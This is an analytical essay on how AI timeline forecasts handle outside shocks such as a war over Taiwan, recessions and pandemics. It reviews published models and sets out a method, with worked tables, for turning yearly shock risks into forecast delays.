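Few of these forecasters tried to predict how a shock would affect technology, and sales were a poor guide to it. In 2001 chip sales came in 54 points below the forecast, while a new generation of chips arrived ahead of the industry's roadmap. Len Jelinek, an analyst at the research firm iSuppli, did predict a technical change. *Slowing Moore's Law* quotes his forecast that Moore's law would stop driving large-scale chip production in 2014 because the machines for the next generations would cost too much. Chipmakers have introduced several generations since then, so he was wrong that it would stop, but progress did slow in the year he named, when the two-year cycle ended. He based his forecast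 on costs inside the industry rather than on outside events.

Forecasts of AI compute have also been both too high and too low. In 2018 OpenAI calculated that the compute used in the largest training runs had been doubling every 3.4 months, and warned against assuming that this would soon stop. At that rate, compute would have doubled 17 times between AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program from October 2017, and the end of GPT-4's training in August 2022, but it doubled only about seven times. Growth had slowed before the pandemic or the chip shortage could have affected it. GPT-3, which OpenAI described in May 2020, used only about twice as much compute as AlphaGo Zero.

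Two forecasts of spending on AI training erred in opposite directions. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, assumed that the most expensive training run would cost $1 billion by 2025. Epoch AI later estimated that Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025, cost about half that much. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters, people with an excellent record on questions about world events, gave median forecasts of about $35 million for 2024 and about $120 million for 2030. Stanford's AI Index estimated that Google had spent about $190 million to train Gemini Ultra, announced in December 2023, which would put spending above the 2030 forecast about six years early. The superforecasters' skill at predicting world events evidently didn't carry over to AI spending.

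## What do AI timeline models assume about shocks?

An AI timeline model gives probabilities for when AI will reach a stated capability. Even if its technical assumptions are right, its dates will be wrong if a war or financial crisis cuts off chips or funding. Model builders can leave shocks out, hope that wide error bars cover them, use judgement to adjust the final result, or assign shocks their own probabilities. The best-known current models mostly leave shocks out, and their documents have not always made this clear.

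### What the main models state

Epoch AI's 2023 Direct Approach model estimates how much training compute would be enough for AI that transforms the economy, and projects when someone will have it. Its default settings give a 70% chance that this happens by 2050, with a median date of 2036. According to *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*, these settings extrapolate historical trends and do not represent the overall view of Epoch AI staff. Anyone who wants to account for an unprecedented war must therefore do so separately. In GATE, a later Epoch AI model, spending on computing depends on expected returns, but the standard run includes no wars or financial crises.

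In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published AI 2027, a scenario in which AI soon automates AI research. Its *Timelines Forecast* (2025) described two models, followed by an "all-things-considered" forecast that also took in geopolitics and macroeconomics. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, put his median for a superhuman coder at 2030, while the model gave December 2028. He later explained that the extra time allowed for unknown flaws in the model, not for a war or a recession.

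In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admitted in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that the group's earlier documents had misleadingly implied an adjustment for non-technical slowdowns. In practice they "hadn't thought much about this", and some of them had assumed the opposite. Their forecasts now assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, for example without a government slowing it. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used a narrower condition in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown".

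Both conditions rule out a pause, but neither makes clear whether the forecast allows for a war that destroys chip factories. Such a war would not be a deliberate slowdown of AI, so the November condition, read literally, does not exclude it. Under the August condition, the answer depends on whether "technically feasible" means feasible with the chips that companies expect to have or with the chips left after the war.

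The group still adjusts its model's results by judgement. In August, Brendan Halstead lowered the chance of an automated coder by January 2030 from the model's 70% to 60%. An automated coder is an AI that the leading company would rather keep than its human software engineers. Halstead's reasons included out-of-date inputs and unknown problems, and Lifland's included a possible shortage of training data, but neither listed a war or a recession.

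The August forecasts for an automated coder also show why wide error bars are a poor substitute for a stated assumption.

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Lifland's range extends less than three years before his median and more than 40 years after it. A three-year delay caused by a war would be small compared with that range. But Kokotajlo's 90% date is only two and a half years after his median, so the same delay could easily push the real date past it. The AI Futures Project attributes the long upper tails to the shape of the distribution and to slower growth in compute and labour in later years. The tails therefore reflect doubts about the technology and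 its inputs, but not necessarily the risk of war.

### Why ordinary recessions are already in the trend

A model that extrapolates a long-run growth rate can reasonably leave out recessions, because a rate measured over several decades already averages good and bad years. Suppose computing power grows by 40% in a normal year and 10% in a recession year, and one year in ten is a recession year. Average growth is then about 37% a year. A forecaster who extrapolates 37% has already allowed for one recession year a decade, and subtracting more for recessions would count them twice.

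Extending a past trend accounts for future recessions only if they occur about as often in the data as they will in the future. Long records of chip prices cover several recessions. The trend in training compute since 2020 covers a pandemic and a chip shortage, but no long financial crisis. Some newer trends are much shorter. One of the August methods relies partly on surveys in which Anthropic's staff estimated how much AI speeds up their coding, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* measures the growth over just seven months. Anyone who extends a trend that short for several years has to allow for a recession separately.

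The historical data behind computing trends don't include a war that closed the fabs of Taiwan or South Korea. This is only weak evidence that the risk is small, because an event with a 1% chance each year has more than a 50% chance of not happening in 60 years. Error bars calculated from past forecasting errors also leave out the effects of such a war.

### Ten probabilities multiplied together

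*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) gives shocks their own probabilities. Ari Allyn-Feuer worked on AI at the drug company GSK and Ted Sanders at OpenAI. They entered the paper in a contest about AI that could do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less, which they took to mean AI already in use on a large scale. The judges' estimates of the chance that AI this capable would exist by 2043 ranged from about 10% to 45%.

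Allyn-Feuer and Sanders listed ten conditions and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones had been met. Multiplying the ten probabilities gives the probability that all the conditions are met. They also made a rougher estimate for 2100.

| Condition | By 2043 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers invent the necessary algorithms | 60% | 85% |
| AI can learn tasks faster than people do | 40% | not needed |
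| AI costs less than $25 an hour for the work of one person | 16% | 75% |
| Companies build cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% | 90% |
| Chip and power production grows enormously | 46% | 99% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% | 90% |
| AI itself does not cause a delay, for example by warning of danger | 90% | 95% |
| War does not derail progress | 70% | 90% |
| A pandemic does not derail progress | 90% | 95% |
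| A depression does not derail progress | 95% | 98% |
| **All conditions together** | **0.4%** | **41%** |

The probabilities of the first five conditions, which are technical and industrial, multiply to 1.1% for 2043. The chance of avoiding all five derailments is 38%, which lowers the total to 0.4%. Derailments therefore remove more than 60% of the remaining probability, but only 1.1% remained before they were counted. On a logarithmic scale, they account for about 18% of the drop from 100% to 0.4%.

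Outside shocks account for even less. Regulation and AI-caused delay are reactions to AI, so only war, pandemic and depression clearly qualify, and the estimated chance of avoiding all three is 60%. Without those three risks, the final figure would be about 0.7%. Even the war estimate is partly about AI, because Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought a country might attack a rival whose AI was about to make the attacker's economy and army obsolete.

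Allyn-Feuer and Sanders relied mainly on other people's forecasts for war. In 2021, six superforecasters had given a median 14% chance of a conflict between China and Taiwan with at least 100 deaths within five years. At a constant yearly risk, that becomes 36% over 15 years. They settled on a 40% chance of some severe war by 2042, after raising their estimate to account for tensions that AI might cause. They then gave such a war a 75% chance of delaying AI past the deadline, which makes the overall chance of a delay from war 30%.

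They counted one depression in about 200 years of American history that had clearly slowed technology. Patent applications fell by more than 40% in the 1930s and didn't return to their earlier peak until the 1960s. One such depression in 200 years implies a chance of about 10% over 20 years, and they assumed that half of them would delay AI past the deadline. They also estimated an 18% chance of a pandemic as bad as the 1918 flu within 20 years, but thought that most pandemics wouldn't make AI miss the deadline. They put the chance of a pandemic causing that much delay at 5% for a natural one and 5% for an engineered one.

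These numbers are rough, but the reasoning is useful. An event that happens once a century on average has an 18% chance of happening in any 20-year period. With five independent dangers of this kind, the chance that at least one happens in that period is 63%. A forecaster who dismisses each one as unlikely could therefore miss that at least one will probably happen.

### Objections and replies

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders accept the objection that a war or a depression would probably delay AI rather than prevent it, but they were estimating the chance of transformative AI by 2043, so a delay past that year counts as a failure. They expected that if it arrived by then at all, it would probably come in the last five years, when even a short delay could make it late. A four-year delay would push an arrival in 2040 past the deadline, but not one in 2030. They therefore advised readers who expected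 such AI within five or ten years to reduce the derailment odds substantially. Their own estimate of the chance of avoiding derailment rises from 38% for 2043 to 72% for 2100, which leaves decades for recovery.

Critics also pointed out that TSMC isn't the only company that can make advanced chips. Samsung seemed to be about one generation behind it and Intel about two, and Nvidia had recently used Samsung for some of its processors. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders replied that they had assumed losing TSMC would delay AI by several years, not make it impossible. Nvidia would have to outbid other customers for Samsung's capacity, adapt its designs to a different manufacturing process and wait for new fabs. If AI companies had already bought most of Samsung's output by then, little would be left to replace TSMC's.

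The reply is convincing about the delay, but the delay has little effect on the final figure. If a severe war had a 50% rather than a 75% chance of pushing AI past the deadline, the war factor would rise from 70% to 80% and the final figure from 0.40% to 0.46%.

The most damaging criticism concerns multiplying a long chain of probabilities. If a forecaster's estimate for each of ten conditions is 10% too low, the product is about 65% too low. A chain can also treat a condition as necessary when the same result could be reached without it. For instance, very efficient algorithms could make up for expensive chips, and AI might transform the economy before anyone builds good robots. One critic compared the method to giving a one-in-32 chance that the sum of five random numbers will be above average, as if each number had to be above average.

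Allyn-Feuer and Sanders knew of this danger. They cite the statistician Nate Silver, who in 2015 gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination by treating it as six hurdles, each with a 50% chance of success. A candidate who has cleared five hurdles is probably stronger than expected, so his chance of clearing the sixth should be higher than 50%. The two argue that their own steps are general enough to cover many routes to AI, and that they made each estimate conditional on success in the earlier steps. For example, they assumed that the world would build fabs much faster if AI was going well. They also offer their 41% figure for 2100 as proof that the method can produce high probabilities.

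That figure shows that the method doesn't always give a tiny answer, but it doesn't show that the estimates for 2043 were right. The criticism matters much more for the technical factors than for the shocks. If pandemics and depressions only ever struck when there was also a war, the chance of avoiding all three would be 70% instead of 60%, a small change next to the uncertainty about the technology.

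### What AI progress since 2023 changes

The technical estimates now look far too low. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that superforecasters, AI researchers and the public had all expected AI to improve more slowly than it did over the previous 18 months. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues forecast that an AI able to replace all of a company's human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

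If these forecasts are even roughly right, the first three factors in the 2023 estimate should be much higher. Raising only the probabilities for algorithms, learning speed and running cost, to 90% each, gives 7.6% instead of 0.4%. This is still not a good forecast, because faster AI progress should also affect the estimates for robots and chip production. But it shows that the three technical factors matter more than shocks, since changing them multiplies the result by 19, while removing war, pandemic and depression would multiply it by only 1.7.

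Progress in AI provides almost no evidence about whether China will invade Taiwan or a new virus will spread. The lack of a severe war over Taiwan since 2023 is also weak evidence about the risk of one. A 40% risk spread evenly over almost 20 years is about 2.6% a year, and even at that risk there was a 91% chance of three and a half years without such a war. There is more evidence about regulation, because the American government has already shown that it will intervene. For example, its order led Anthropic to withdraw two models for 19 days.

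Shocks also lower a forecast by more percentage points when the technology looks more likely to work. In the original estimate, the five derailment factors together lowered the probability by less than one percentage point, from 1.1% to 0.4%. With the three higher technical factors, they lower it by about 12 points, from 20% to 7.6%. If a forecaster thought that AI would almost certainly be ready by 2043 without derailment, then derailment would account for most of their remaining doubt.

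### A war that isn't about AI

AI forecasters have usually treated a war over Taiwan as a consequence of AI. In the original AI 2027 scenario, China considers an invasion or blockade because the United States has more computing power. AI 2027 also reports that Taiwan is sometimes invaded when its team runs the scenario as a role-playing exercise, which starts after AI has overtaken human programmers.

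*Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* argues that a war over Taiwan could easily come before advanced AI. China has been building invasion barges and practising landings with civilian ferries, and its army has reportedly aimed to be ready for a conflict over Taiwan by 2027. Its leaders may also want to act before slower growth and an ageing population weaken the country. These reasons are unrelated to AI. When the essay appeared, the prediction market Manifold put the chance of an invasion at 22% by the end of 2027 and 37% before 2030, apparently without counting blockades. The essay's author, who claims no expertise on China, thought 22% was a bit high and had bet against it.

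According to the essay, a model can reasonably leave such a war out, but forecasters should say so clearly and estimate the probability of any omitted shock that is fairly likely. Its author had hardly seen anyone do this, though in 2023 Allyn-Feuer and Sanders had estimated the risk of war.

An earlier piece, *An “Optimistic” 2027 Timeline*, keeps most of AI 2027's technical assumptions but adds a trade war, a depression and an invasion of Taiwan in late 2026, during which TSMC's engineers destroy their own factory. In this scenario, AI still becomes slightly better than people at most computer tasks, but replacing the lost fabs takes more than four years and superhuman AI doesn't arrive this decade. The depression and the invasion haven't happened. A scenario like this can show how a shock might affect AI progress, but it doesn't include a probability, so it can't be used to correct a forecast.

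The main reply to the essay is that if advanced AI arrives soon, there is less time for a war to happen first. Kokotajlo objected in the comments that the essay's summary made his group's timelines sound too long. The essay now has a footnote acknowledging that anyone confident that the world will be well on the way to superintelligence before 2030 should give its argument less weight.

That reply is stronger now. The superforecasters' 14% over five years is about 3% a year, while Manifold's figures imply about 10% a year for 2028 and 2029. The essay was responding to a model run that put superintelligence in 2034, then roughly eight years away. Over eight years, the chance of a war is 22% at the lower rate and 57% at the higher one. If AI that can automate white-collar work is only a year away, the chance that a war comes first is 3–10%. Even a war that came first might start too late to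 matter, because AI companies would still have the machines they were already using.

But the November forecasts are far from certain, and most of the risk comes from the cases where AI arrives later than they predict. Suppose this kind of AI is equally likely to take one year or ten. If the chance of war is 3% a year, the overall chance of a war coming first is about 15%, and nine tenths of that comes from the ten-year case. A possible war should therefore change the late dates in a forecast much more than the early ones.

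The effect of shocks also depends on which milestone is being forecast. An AI that replaces researchers could run in existing data centres, but AI that does most of the world's work would need many more chips and robots, so it would be exposed to shocks for longer. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, cites a survey of AI researchers in which the median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Both dates now look very late, but the gap between them shows how much longer the second milestone might take.

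Sarma and colleagues recommend independent stress tests of influential timeline models, and forecasts that show how the dates would change under different conditions. These would be more useful than a single forecast with an unknown allowance for war, because readers could adjust them to their own estimates of the risk. If a group wrote that its median assumes no war over Taiwan and that it puts the risk of one at 3% a year, readers who think the risk is 10% could adjust the date accordingly.

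## How should a shock be put into an AI forecast?

Adjusting a forecast for a possible shock means converting the yearly risk of that shock into an amount of time by which to shift the forecast. The arithmetic is simple, so most of the difficulty is in choosing the inputs.

### The steps

1. Choose a hazard rate, *h*, the probability that the shock happens in a given year if it hasn't happened yet. The chance of at least one shock in *T* years is 1 − (1 − *h*)^*T*.
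2. Choose a size. A lost chip factory reduces the supply of new machines, while a power shortage can also switch off existing ones.
3. Choose how long the disruption lasts.
4. Choose a response: catch-up, level shift or slope change.
5. Convert the lost compute into a delay by multiplying lost doublings by the doubling time, then decide how much of that delay carries over to AI capability.
6. Add the delay only to those cases in which the shock comes before the milestone, and combine them with the cases in which it doesn't.

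The assumed response to a shock can matter more than the size of the shock. The table below assumes a shock that stops all growth in computing power for one year. With catch-up, growth then runs 50% faster than before the shock until computing power returns to its old path. With a slope change, growth resumes but stays 20% slower than before the shock permanently.

| Response | Milestone due 2 years after the shock begins | Milestone due 10 years after |
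|---|---|---|
| Catch-up | 4 months late | on time |
| Level shift | 1 year late | 1 year late |
| Slope change | 1.5 years late | 3.5 years late |

A level shift is a sensible default because past surprises in technology costs have mostly accumulated instead of fading. A forecast that assumes catch-up needs a specific reason, such as that a factory has closed but its technology still exists.

### A worked example

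Suppose an AI capability would arrive in exactly five years without a shock, and a shock with a 4% chance of occurring each year would delay it by three years. The chance that the shock occurs within the five years is 1 − 0.96^5, or 18.5%, so the shock risk delays the average arrival date by 0.185 × 3 = 0.55 years, a little under seven months.

The capability arrives in year five with a probability of 81.5% and in year eight with a probability of 18.5%. The seven-month delay is the average of these outcomes and does not occur in any single case. The median stays at five years because most cases have no shock, but the date by which the capability has a 90% chance of existing moves from year five to year eight.

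Real forecasts spread the probability of arrival over many years. The next table starts from a forecast with a 10% chance of arrival within two years, 50% within five and 90% within 12.5, following a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. The same shock delays arrival by three years whenever the shock comes first.

| | Without the shock | With the shock | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% date | 2.0 years | 2.05 years | under 3 weeks |
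| Median | 5.0 years | 5.5 years | 6 months |
| Mean | 6.5 years | 7.1 years | 8 months |
| 90% date | 12.5 years | 13.9 years | 17 months |

The median moves less than the mean because a delay changes the median only when it moves an arrival from before the median to after it. Postponing an arrival from year 20 to year 23, both after the median, raises the mean but doesn't change the median. The late tail moves most, partly because the shock has had more time to happen, with a chance of 8% within two years and 40% within 12.5. Late arrivals are also thinly spread, so the 90% date has to move further to cover the same amount of probability. A forecast that gives only a median therefore leaves out most of the effect of a shock.

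### From compute to capability

For the fifth step, a forecaster needs to know how capability depends on compute. The model by Whitfill and colleagues links the time horizon *Y* to training compute *C*, algorithmic efficiency *A* and experimental compute *E*. From this model, the forecaster can derive a rule for slowdowns in two simple steps.

Write *g*(*X*) for the logarithmic growth rate of any quantity *X*, and let γ be the percentage by which the time horizon rises when *A* × *C* rises by 1%. The growth rate of a product is the sum of the growth rates of its parts, so

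*g*(*Y*) = γ × [*g*(*A*) + *g*(*C*)]

The model's equation for algorithmic progress, divided by *A*, becomes

*g*(*A*) ∝ *E*^λ / *A*^β

If algorithms improve too quickly, the bottom of this fraction outgrows the top and progress slows. If they improve too slowly, the opposite happens. Progress settles where both grow at the same rate, which means that *g*(*A*) = (λ/β) × *g*(*E*). If training and experiments keep fixed shares of a lab's research compute, both grow at that compute's rate, *g*, and

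*g*(*Y*) = γ × (1 + λ/β) × *g*

The time horizon's growth rate is therefore proportional to that of compute as long as γ is constant. Whitfill and colleagues infer a constant γ because time horizons and OpenAI's research compute both grew at steady rates up to 2025. They put γ at about 0.45 and use an estimate of 0.95 for λ/β, so the time horizon grows at nearly nine tenths the rate of compute.

Their test on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families supports a constant γ. A single slope for all 30 data points explained 91% of the variation in time horizon left after they allowed for differences between families and benchmarks. The figure rose to 95% when they corrected for how efficiently each model divided its compute between size and training data. The fit is good, but they inferred most of the time horizons from other benchmarks, and their direct measurements of Llama were less careful than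 usual.

They then applied the formula to OpenAI's own spending projections, in which compute grows at roughly the old rate until about 2028 and more slowly afterwards. On those projections, AI that completes one-month tasks with 50% reliability arrives in 2033, compared with 2029 on the old trend. For 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. It is longer because more reliable AI comes later, so more of the progress towards it happens during the slow period.

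The delays could be longer if compute has diminishing returns. When Whitfill and colleagues let γ fall as compute grew, the delay for one-week tasks rose from two years to seven. Adding human researchers to the model made less difference, with halved compute growth cutting the growth of the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%.

### What the 2026 evidence changes

These projected dates quickly became outdated. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months and had reached up to 27 hours for public models. They work at METR, which introduced the measure. A working month is about 167 hours, which is 2.6 doublings above 27 hours. At the November pace, public models would reach it around the autumn of 2027, before the slowdown in OpenAI's projection begins.

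Time horizons used to double about every seven months, according to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), so their growth rate has nearly doubled. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found a similar change in an index that combines many benchmarks, which grew about 90% faster from April 2024. These speedups undermine the assumption of steady growth from which Whitfill and colleagues inferred a constant γ.

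Their formula can still show how large the change is. If γ is still 0.45, a doubling every 3.6 months requires *A* × *C* to grow about 160-fold a year. If training compute grows fivefold, algorithms must improve about 32-fold. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* estimated that algorithms improve only about sixfold a year. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) used a different method and estimated 16-fold to 60-fold. That range is for how quickly later models match an existing capability, which may be easier than reaching a new one.

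Measuring AI progress by how long tasks take people may be part of the problem. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that tasks taking people two minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks taking 30 minutes. Progressing from three-minute tasks to half-hour tasks was therefore much easier than progressing from half-hour tasks to five-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases. But models had passed the easier range before 2026, so it can't explain the latest growth.

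The doubling time seems fairly reliable. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for errors in the human completion times and found that doubling times changed by less than 10%. But the time horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At the current pace, an error of that size would move a milestone's forecast date by about four months.

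AI appears less capable in work inside AI companies than on benchmarks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared benchmark-based estimates with figures from OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI. At 80% reliability, the benchmark estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Real work includes vague instructions and results that are hard to check, so a forecast about jobs or research should probably use a slower measure than a forecast about benchmarks.

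### Did algorithms replace compute?

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, reported in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that algorithmic progress had dominated recent gains in capability. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10^26 operations in training. That ceiling is about five times the training compute of GPT-4, which OpenAI finished training in 2022. If training compute had grown fivefold each year, it would have been 625 times GPT-4's after four years.

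backslashN (2026) points out in *backslashN's Shortform* that the figure includes the later stages of training. A reply there notes that the word "most" means Anthropic's largest models could have used more. Even so, the size of one training run is now a poor guide to a company's progress.

Compute still matters. A company could use an enormous amount of it on experiments to learn how to train a fairly small model. Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. His colleague Sam McCandlish expects progress to speed up as AI does more of the research, even without much larger training runs, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

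AI already seems to be speeding up AI research considerably. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal data and staff interviews. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to three times, and that AI probably caused most of the speed-up. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop the speed-up from continuing. However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the conclusion.

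Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, estimates that AI accounts for less than half of the speed-up, compared with METR's 80%. The estimate allows for AI's effect on compute spending: if AI lets researchers test more ideas, Anthropic has a reason to give them more compute for the tests.

Anthropic's faster pace could also have a cause other than AI doing research. According to a comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page by nostalgebraist, who writes about AI, OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when coding agents were still weak. The usual explanation for that jump is large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results. Anthropic may have made the same change a year later. If so, its faster pace may not last. *METR Time Horizons* predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once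 reinforcement learning took up a large share of spending and could no longer grow faster than the total, but growth hadn't slowed by November 2026.

The effect of a chip shortage depends on which of these explanations is right. A shortage would slow companies a lot if they advanced by increasing the compute for reinforcement learning and experiments, and less if they advanced mainly because researchers found better methods.

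### How much of a compute delay carries over?

The formula that Tadepalli uses, from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, makes the difference easier to see:

speed of software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If a shock halves research compute but doesn't change labour, progress slows by 27%, since 0.5^0.45 is 0.73. If AI doubles effective labour at the same time, progress is 7% faster than before the shock. But the AI systems that do research need chips too. If they supply nearly all the labour and the shock halves that labour too, progress slows by half. Automating research therefore protects a lab from a chip shortage only if the lab can keep those systems running.

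Most shocks to chip production would stop growth without removing any machines. The Whitfill model gives three estimates of what happens if a lab's compute doesn't grow for 20 months:

| What drives algorithmic progress | Delay in time horizons |
|---|---|
| Experiments alone | 20 months |
| Experiments and human researchers, whose number grows 1.6-fold a year | about 18 months |
| Experiments and AI researchers, whose effective labour grows tenfold a year | about 12 months |

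The last row extends their formula, and the tenfold figure is only an illustration. The row also assumes that each AI researcher needs less compute as software improves, since the lab gets no new chips for them. The model can't represent a software-only intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself ever faster on a fixed stock of chips. A chip shortage that began after such an explosion was under way would hardly delay it.

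Some algorithmic methods improve efficiency more in larger training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives the invented example of a method that makes a training run of 10^20 operations 1.1 times as efficient but a run of 10^25 operations four times as efficient. A lab whose compute stopped growing would miss the larger gains. Davidson expects this loss to be small, because companies probably measure their algorithmic gains over a few months, in which compute doesn't grow much. In another of his examples, a threefold gain becomes 2.5-fold when compute stays fixed.

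A proposal to slow AI deliberately provides a check on these conversions. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that capping AI capabilities research at 15% of companies' compute from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year. In their example, a company starts with 64% of its compute in this research, so the cap reduces its research compute by about two doublings. If research compute otherwise grows fivefold a year, the delay rule gives 11 months. The agreement is encouraging, but both calculations depend on uncertain growth rates.

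For now, a forecaster could reasonably assume that a delay in compute delays capability by between half and all of that time, and use the lower end for milestones that AI might reach through its own research. Better data would narrow this range. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how much of the company's AI research is done by AI and how the company divides its compute. If other labs published the same figures, forecasters could see which input was limiting those labs.

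### The odds of a war over Taiwan

A war over Taiwan is the hardest test of the method because people disagree about both how likely it is and how much damage it would do. The superforecasters' estimate implies a risk of 3% a year, while the Manifold odds quoted in *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* imply about 10%.

An AI forecaster needs the chance that Taiwan stops exporting chips, and neither figure measures exactly that. The superforecasters' figure would include a clash at sea that killed more than 100 people, even if no fab closed. A blockade could stop exports without counting as an invasion on Manifold.

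More recent reporting suggests the risk varies from year to year. American officials think an invasion before 2028 is unlikely, according to The Straits Times' *US sees Chinese invasion of Taiwan unlikely in 2027 despite 2027 timeline* (2026). Anti-corruption campaigns have set back China's military preparations, and Beijing hopes Taiwan's 2028 election will produce a friendlier government. If the pro-independence ruling party wins again, China may consider force. A hazard rate of 2% for 2027 and 5% a year from 2028 would fit this account. It gives a 20% chance of war by the end of 2031, compared with 14% at a steady 3% and 41% at a steady 10%.

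### Twenty months or fifteen years?

The essay on Taiwan cites one estimate of the damage in which other companies would need 20 months to catch up with TSMC, and another in which world production of microprocessors would fall to the level of the early 2000s for perhaps 15 years.

Twenty months is probably too short for a full recovery. A company that matched TSMC's technology would still have to match its output, and a new leading-edge fab takes four to five years. TSMC has been producing chips in Arizona since late 2024 and plans at least five more fabs there. Intel has advanced fabs in the United States, and Samsung has them in South Korea. But these sites also rely on Taiwanese materials and parts, and TSMC's most experienced engineers are in Taiwan.

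A fifteen-year delay seems too long, because three leading-edge fabs could be built one after another in that time. The estimate makes sense only if lost skills and suppliers are much harder to replace than buildings. Governments would also spend almost anything to replace what was lost. A delay of about five years is a reasonable middle case.

The machines already installed would reduce the effect of a shock at first. If the world's stock of AI computing power triples again in 2026, it will end the year at 60 million H100-equivalents, 40 million of them new. Suppose a war then stops Taiwanese production for 20 months, and fabs elsewhere supply AI chips at a tenth of the 2026 rate. By the end of the stoppage, the stock would reach 67 million instead of the 374 million expected if it had kept tripling each year, a delay of about 19 months. If the other fabs supplied a quarter of the 2026 rate,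 the delay would still be 17 months. Existing fabs outside Taiwan therefore make little difference to the delay unless they can expand quickly.

A leading lab could face a shorter delay than the world as a whole. A lab with a tenth of the world's AI compute could triple its share by outbidding other users. That would make up for a full year of normal growth and cut the lab's delay from 19 months to about seven. But governments might want those machines for the war, and only a few labs could triple their shares at the same time.

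Installed chips offer much less protection over 15 years. If each chip lasts six years and factories make four million H100-equivalents a year, the stock eventually shrinks to 24 million, well under half its size when the war began.

The next table shows how far each combination pushes back the average date of a milestone that would otherwise arrive at the end of 2031, assuming that a delay in compute delays capability by the same amount.

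| Hazard rate | Chance of war by then | 20-month delay | 5-year delay | 15-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% a year | 14% | 3 months | 8 months | 2.1 years |
| 2% in 2027, then 5% a year | 20% | 4 months | 1.0 year | 3.0 years |
| 10% a year | 41% | 8 months | 2.0 years | 6.1 years |

The results range from three months to six years, and the damage estimates cause more of the spread than the odds do. A forecaster can combine the damage estimates by weighting them. With 60% on a delay of 20 months, 35% on five years and 5% on 15 years, the average delay if war comes is 3.5 years. At a 20% chance of war, this adds about eight months to the average date. More than a fifth of that comes from the 15-year case, despite its 5% weight. A forecaster who reports a mean should therefore say how much of it comes from a very unlikely outcome.

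If the milestone would otherwise have a fixed date, none of these combinations moves the median, because the chance of war is below 50% in every row. The risk of war also has much less effect on the forecast for a milestone at the end of 2027. At a 2% hazard rate, even a five-year delay adds only about five weeks to the average date.

### Several shocks at once

A war over Taiwan would probably bring a recession, a credit crisis and new export controls. A forecaster who gave each its own probability and added up the delays could count the same lost year several times. If chips don't arrive for two years and investors also refuse to pay for data centres during those years, the total delay is about two years, not four.

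Correlation matters even when the delays do add up. Suppose two shocks each have a 10% chance of happening and each cause a two-year delay:

| | No delay | 2-year delay | 4-year delay | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent shocks | 81% | 18% | 1% | 0.4 years |
| Shocks that always come together | 90% | none | 10% | 0.4 years |

The average delay is the same, but a four-year delay is ten times as likely when the shocks come together. If the two delays overlap completely, the longest possible delay is two years and the average falls to 0.2 years.

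Writing a few complete scenarios is usually easier than estimating how every pair of shocks is related. One scenario might be a war with a deep recession and another a recession alone. The forecaster gives each scenario one probability and one total delay, and makes sure no year belongs to two scenarios.

Some shocks would speed AI up. Military orders sped up the development of early computers and chips, and a government that came to see AI as decisive in a war might take computing power from other users and give it to one project. In the calculation, a speed-up counts as a negative delay, but it can't be larger than the time remaining before the milestone. For example, a programme that saves two years on a milestone ten years away can save at most six months on one due in six months.

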